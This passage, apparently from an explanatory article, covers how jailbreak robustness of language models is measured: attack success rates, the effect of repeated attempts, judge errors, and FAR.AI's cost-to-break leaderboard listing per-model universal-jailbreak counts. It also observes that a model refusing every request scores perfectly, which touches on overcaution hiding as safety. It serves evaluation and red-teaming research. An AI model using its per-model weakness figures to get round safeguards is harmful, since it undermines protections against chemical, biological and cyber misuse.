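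Robust training also has side effects that the ranking doesn't show. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-trained models are badly underconfident. Their predicted probabilities are off by 21 points on average, compared with 4 for an ordinary network, although rescaling the logits fixes much of this. These models are also worse at recognising images that belong to none of their classes. Their robustness is uneven across classes, and ℓ∞ attacks reduce accuracy far more on deer than on most other classes. Croce and colleagues state that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy.

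## Applying the metric to language models

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so most robustness tests check whether it still refuses harmful requests when someone tries to make it comply. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which here is normally calculated over all requests in the test, including any that the model would have answered without an attack.

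| Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Test image with its correct label | Harmful request that the model should refuse |
| Every change within ε | No agreed set, only the attacks an evaluator chooses to run |
| Wrong label | Reply that a judge scores as harmful |
| Clean accuracy | Share of harmful requests refused without an attack |
| Robust accuracy under one attack | One minus the attack success rate |
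| Per-example worst case | Share of requests on which every attack fails |
| Random restarts | Repeated attempts at the same request |

Some of these parallels are weak. Language models have no agreed set of permitted changes to the input, so there is no true robust accuracy for the measured figure to approach. The worst case over one benchmark's attacks may also be a poor predictor of how a model does against other attacks. It is harder to tell whether an attack succeeded than it is for an image, where anyone can check the label. The judge is usually another language model, which can mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. The measured success rate can therefore be too high as well as too low, so it can't serve as a bound.

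A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, as does the classifier that answers "ship" to every image. Evaluators should therefore report the attack success rate together with how often the model helps with harmless requests.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability has a definite meaning only if the evaluator states what counts as success, which requests the test is meant to represent, and what the attacker may do. NIST's draft taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. All of these can be specified for text without defining a norm.

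### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models. In its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The table shows the chance the formula gives for more attempts.

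| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | almost 100% |

With one attempt, the attacker is four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against the other model, but with 200 attempts the two models look almost equally weak. The number of attempts affects the score much as ε does for images, so a curve of success rate against number of attempts is more informative than the rate at a single number.

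These figures are probably too high for an attacker who keeps repeating one request, because some requests are much harder than others. If request r succeeds with probability p_r on each attempt, the rate of at least one success in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_r)ᵏ over the requests. This average can't exceed the value the formula gives for the mean probability, and it can be far lower. All three cases below have a mean success probability of 1.4% per attempt.

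| Chance of success per attempt | Success over 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1.4% on every request | 51% |
| 2.8% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 38% |
| 70% on 2% of the requests, 0% on the rest | 2% |

Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests from two older Meta models, under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies varied much more, because the settings changed how evenly the successes were spread over the requests.

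Attempts can also affect each other. An attacker may learn from failures and become more likely to succeed, which makes the formula's figure too low. A provider that closes accounts after suspicious requests makes later attempts harder. Successes can also be spread unevenly across attackers, as in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026. About 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, and the 4,508 participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each. If every participant had made that many independent attempts, each with a 2.8% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 (26%) did. Some participants may have been far more skilled than others, or most may have given up after a few tries, but the totals don't show which.

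### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison in which a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack got 392 replies per request and counted as successful if the best of them was harmful. The established attack got one reply. With 392 independent tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is better.

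Another study gave 17 attack methods about 50 attempts each and compared them with a baseline that tried each unaltered request once. On one of Meta's models, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests and the baseline on 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, using a different judge, it reached 83%. Most of the best method's apparent advantage therefore came from the number of attempts, and the remaining five points may be due to the different judge.

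"Attempt" also needs a definition. In Gray Swan's contest, every message from a participant is an attempt, so a conversation of 20 messages counts as 20 attempts. Another benchmark might count the whole conversation as one attempt, which would give the same attacker a much higher success rate per attempt.

The requests also have to match. In the study of 17 methods, the 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of AI companies, and the authors reported success rates above 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such requests may only show that the model answers questions it is allowed to answer.

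### What judge errors do to the score

Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly scores as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of the successes against the first model and 90% against the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of the failures as successes. Overall accuracy is not enough to correct a score, so evaluators should publish the judge's rates of missed successes and false alarms for each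 model and attack.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changes such as a different style of reply could increase by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful replies that a judge missed. A model could therefore look safer merely because the judge misses more harmful replies written in its style.

A judge's false alarms matter more when each request is attempted many times. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless replies, and a model refuses every time. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 50 refusals to the same request is 1 − 0.977⁵⁰, or 69%. The model would appear to fail on more than two thirds of the requests even though it never produced a harmful reply.

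*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests this with 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 to make attacks and defences comparable. HarmBench also has its own trained judge. The audit ran five attack methods on four open models and used one judge to pick out replies that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these replies and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

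The audit ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's judge, for example, correctly classified 45% of one model's replies to unaltered requests and 58% of another's.

The "coin flip" in the title applies only to these difficult replies. The researchers had already removed every reply the initial judge scored as safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. A judge can be right about nearly all the replies in a benchmark and still do no better than chance on the ones that look harmful. But those replies determine the success rate, and an attack that samples thousands of replies will collect many of them.

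To correct for false alarms, the audit multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. The correction doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed. The audit also recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. At a precision of 22%, one flagged reply is probably a false alarm, but the chance that at least one of five is harmful is 71% if the errors are independent. Adding more judges helps less, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong on some requests.

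### FAR.AI's leaderboard: the cost of a reliable attack

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measure robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend. Their test has 360 requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They prepared 1,500 attack variants, 1,000 of them random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an expert. They call a variant a "universal jailbreak" for a model if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one area.

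To limit the number of runs, the researchers first tried each variant on eight requests per area and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than four. They tested the remaining variants on 24 other requests with the same 50% threshold, then ran only those that passed on the full set of 72. A variant with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of passing the eight-request stage.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
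|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost is the total spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find just one:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried × redundancy

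The hypothetical attacker tries each variant on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on 95 more, for a total of 103. If 10% of the variants reach confirmation, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per variant. The redundancy factor raises the effort when the successful variants are near-copies of each other, because a search is less likely to find one of them when they are clustered together than when they are unrelated.

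For the models without a universal jailbreak, the estimate uses the rule of three. If none of n randomly chosen variants works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n would. If 1,000 variants fail, an attacker would have to try more than 333 on average to find one that works. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound on the cost to an attacker who searches at random among similar variants. It is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which is more robust.

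The dollar amounts depend heavily on assumptions. Without the eight-request screening, the median estimate across the five areas rises from $164 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Halving a model's price would halve the cost of breaking it, even if its safeguards stayed the same. The two measures of cost can also identify different areas as a model's weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, calls cyber Grok 4.5's weakest area, at an average of $24 per jailbreak. But the estimated cost of finding one is $206 in cyber, the highest of the four areas in which Grok 4.5 had any universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues found, however, that the order of the models stayed the same under every setting they tried.

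The leaderboard's 75% threshold is closer to the strongest-single-attack rule than to the per-request worst case. If three variants each succeed on a different third of the requests, together they succeed on every request, but none of them counts as a universal jailbreak. The cost estimate also behaves partly like an average, because adding 1,000 useless variants to the pool would roughly double the number an attacker has to try and make the model look more robust. The two columns of counts show how much the pool matters. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert ones.

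Timm and colleagues leave out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Adaptive testing generally lowers reported robustness, so a model may have universal jailbreaks even if their tests found none.

### How the judge affects FAR.AI's results

FAR.AI's judge scores each reply on compliance, relevance to the request and harmful content, and flags a reply only if all three scores pass a threshold. On 600 replies labelled by people, it agreed with the label 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. These figures slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because the researchers rechecked only the 84 labels that disagreed with the judge, which could only raise the agreement. They changed 18 of those labels, and agreement rose from 86.0% to 89.0%.

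The judge's misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it appears. By the formula above, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to get a measured rate of 75%. In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 harmful replies, so an attack that worked on every request would have an expected score of 67% and would usually fall below the threshold. None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology, and judge error could be part of the reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert variants passed the threshold in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Also, the labelled sample for the two weaker models deliberately included about as many failures as successes, so the judge may miss fewer harmful replies when an attack nearly always works.

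Timm and colleagues argue that judge errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the error rates were similar across them. This holds for false alarms, but the share of missed successes is known only for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the labelled replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successes for the judge to miss. Still, finding no successes among 200 randomly chosen replies is good evidence that those models were harder to break, and the gap between 0 and 63 universal jailbreaks is too large for plausible judge errors to explain.

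### Why the benchmarks could rank models differently

Gray Swan's chance of a break within one attempt is best read as an average over attacks and requests, so it depends on the mix of attacks, as DEEPSEC's averages do. In the biological test, the chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, and the two models ranked in the same order in the chemical test.

The table compares the possible scores for three imaginary models, each tested against 1,000 attacks with one attempt per request. For simplicity, replies are not random and the judge makes no mistakes.

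| Model | Average success per attempt | Universal jailbreaks | Requests broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: one attack works on every request, the others never | 0.1% | 1 | 100% |
| Y: each attack works on 10% of requests, and together they cover all of them | 10% | 0 | 100% |
| Z: every attack works on the same 10% of requests | 10% | 0 | 10% |

Model X is the safest by average attack success but the least safe by number of universal jailbreaks. Only the per-request worst case distinguishes Y from Z. An attacker who knows the one good attack will do best against X, while one who tries attacks at random will do better against Y or Z. An attacker with time to try every attack will succeed on every request against X and Y.

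FAR.AI's launch statement applies the worst case across models as well as attacks, because an attacker can switch to another model when one refuses. On this view, the security of the whole field depends on the weakest models an attacker can reach, even if the average attack success rate across all models is low.

When a model's replies are random, the per-request worst case is the success probability of the best attack on each request, averaged over the requests. Estimating it takes several replies to each request under each attack, plus fresh replies to score the best attack, as with randomised classifiers. With 360 requests, 1,500 variants and ten replies each, that would be 5.4 million replies per model, which helps explain why FAR.AI screens its variants. A smaller benchmark could do this with a few dozen requests and a few strong, dissimilar attacks.
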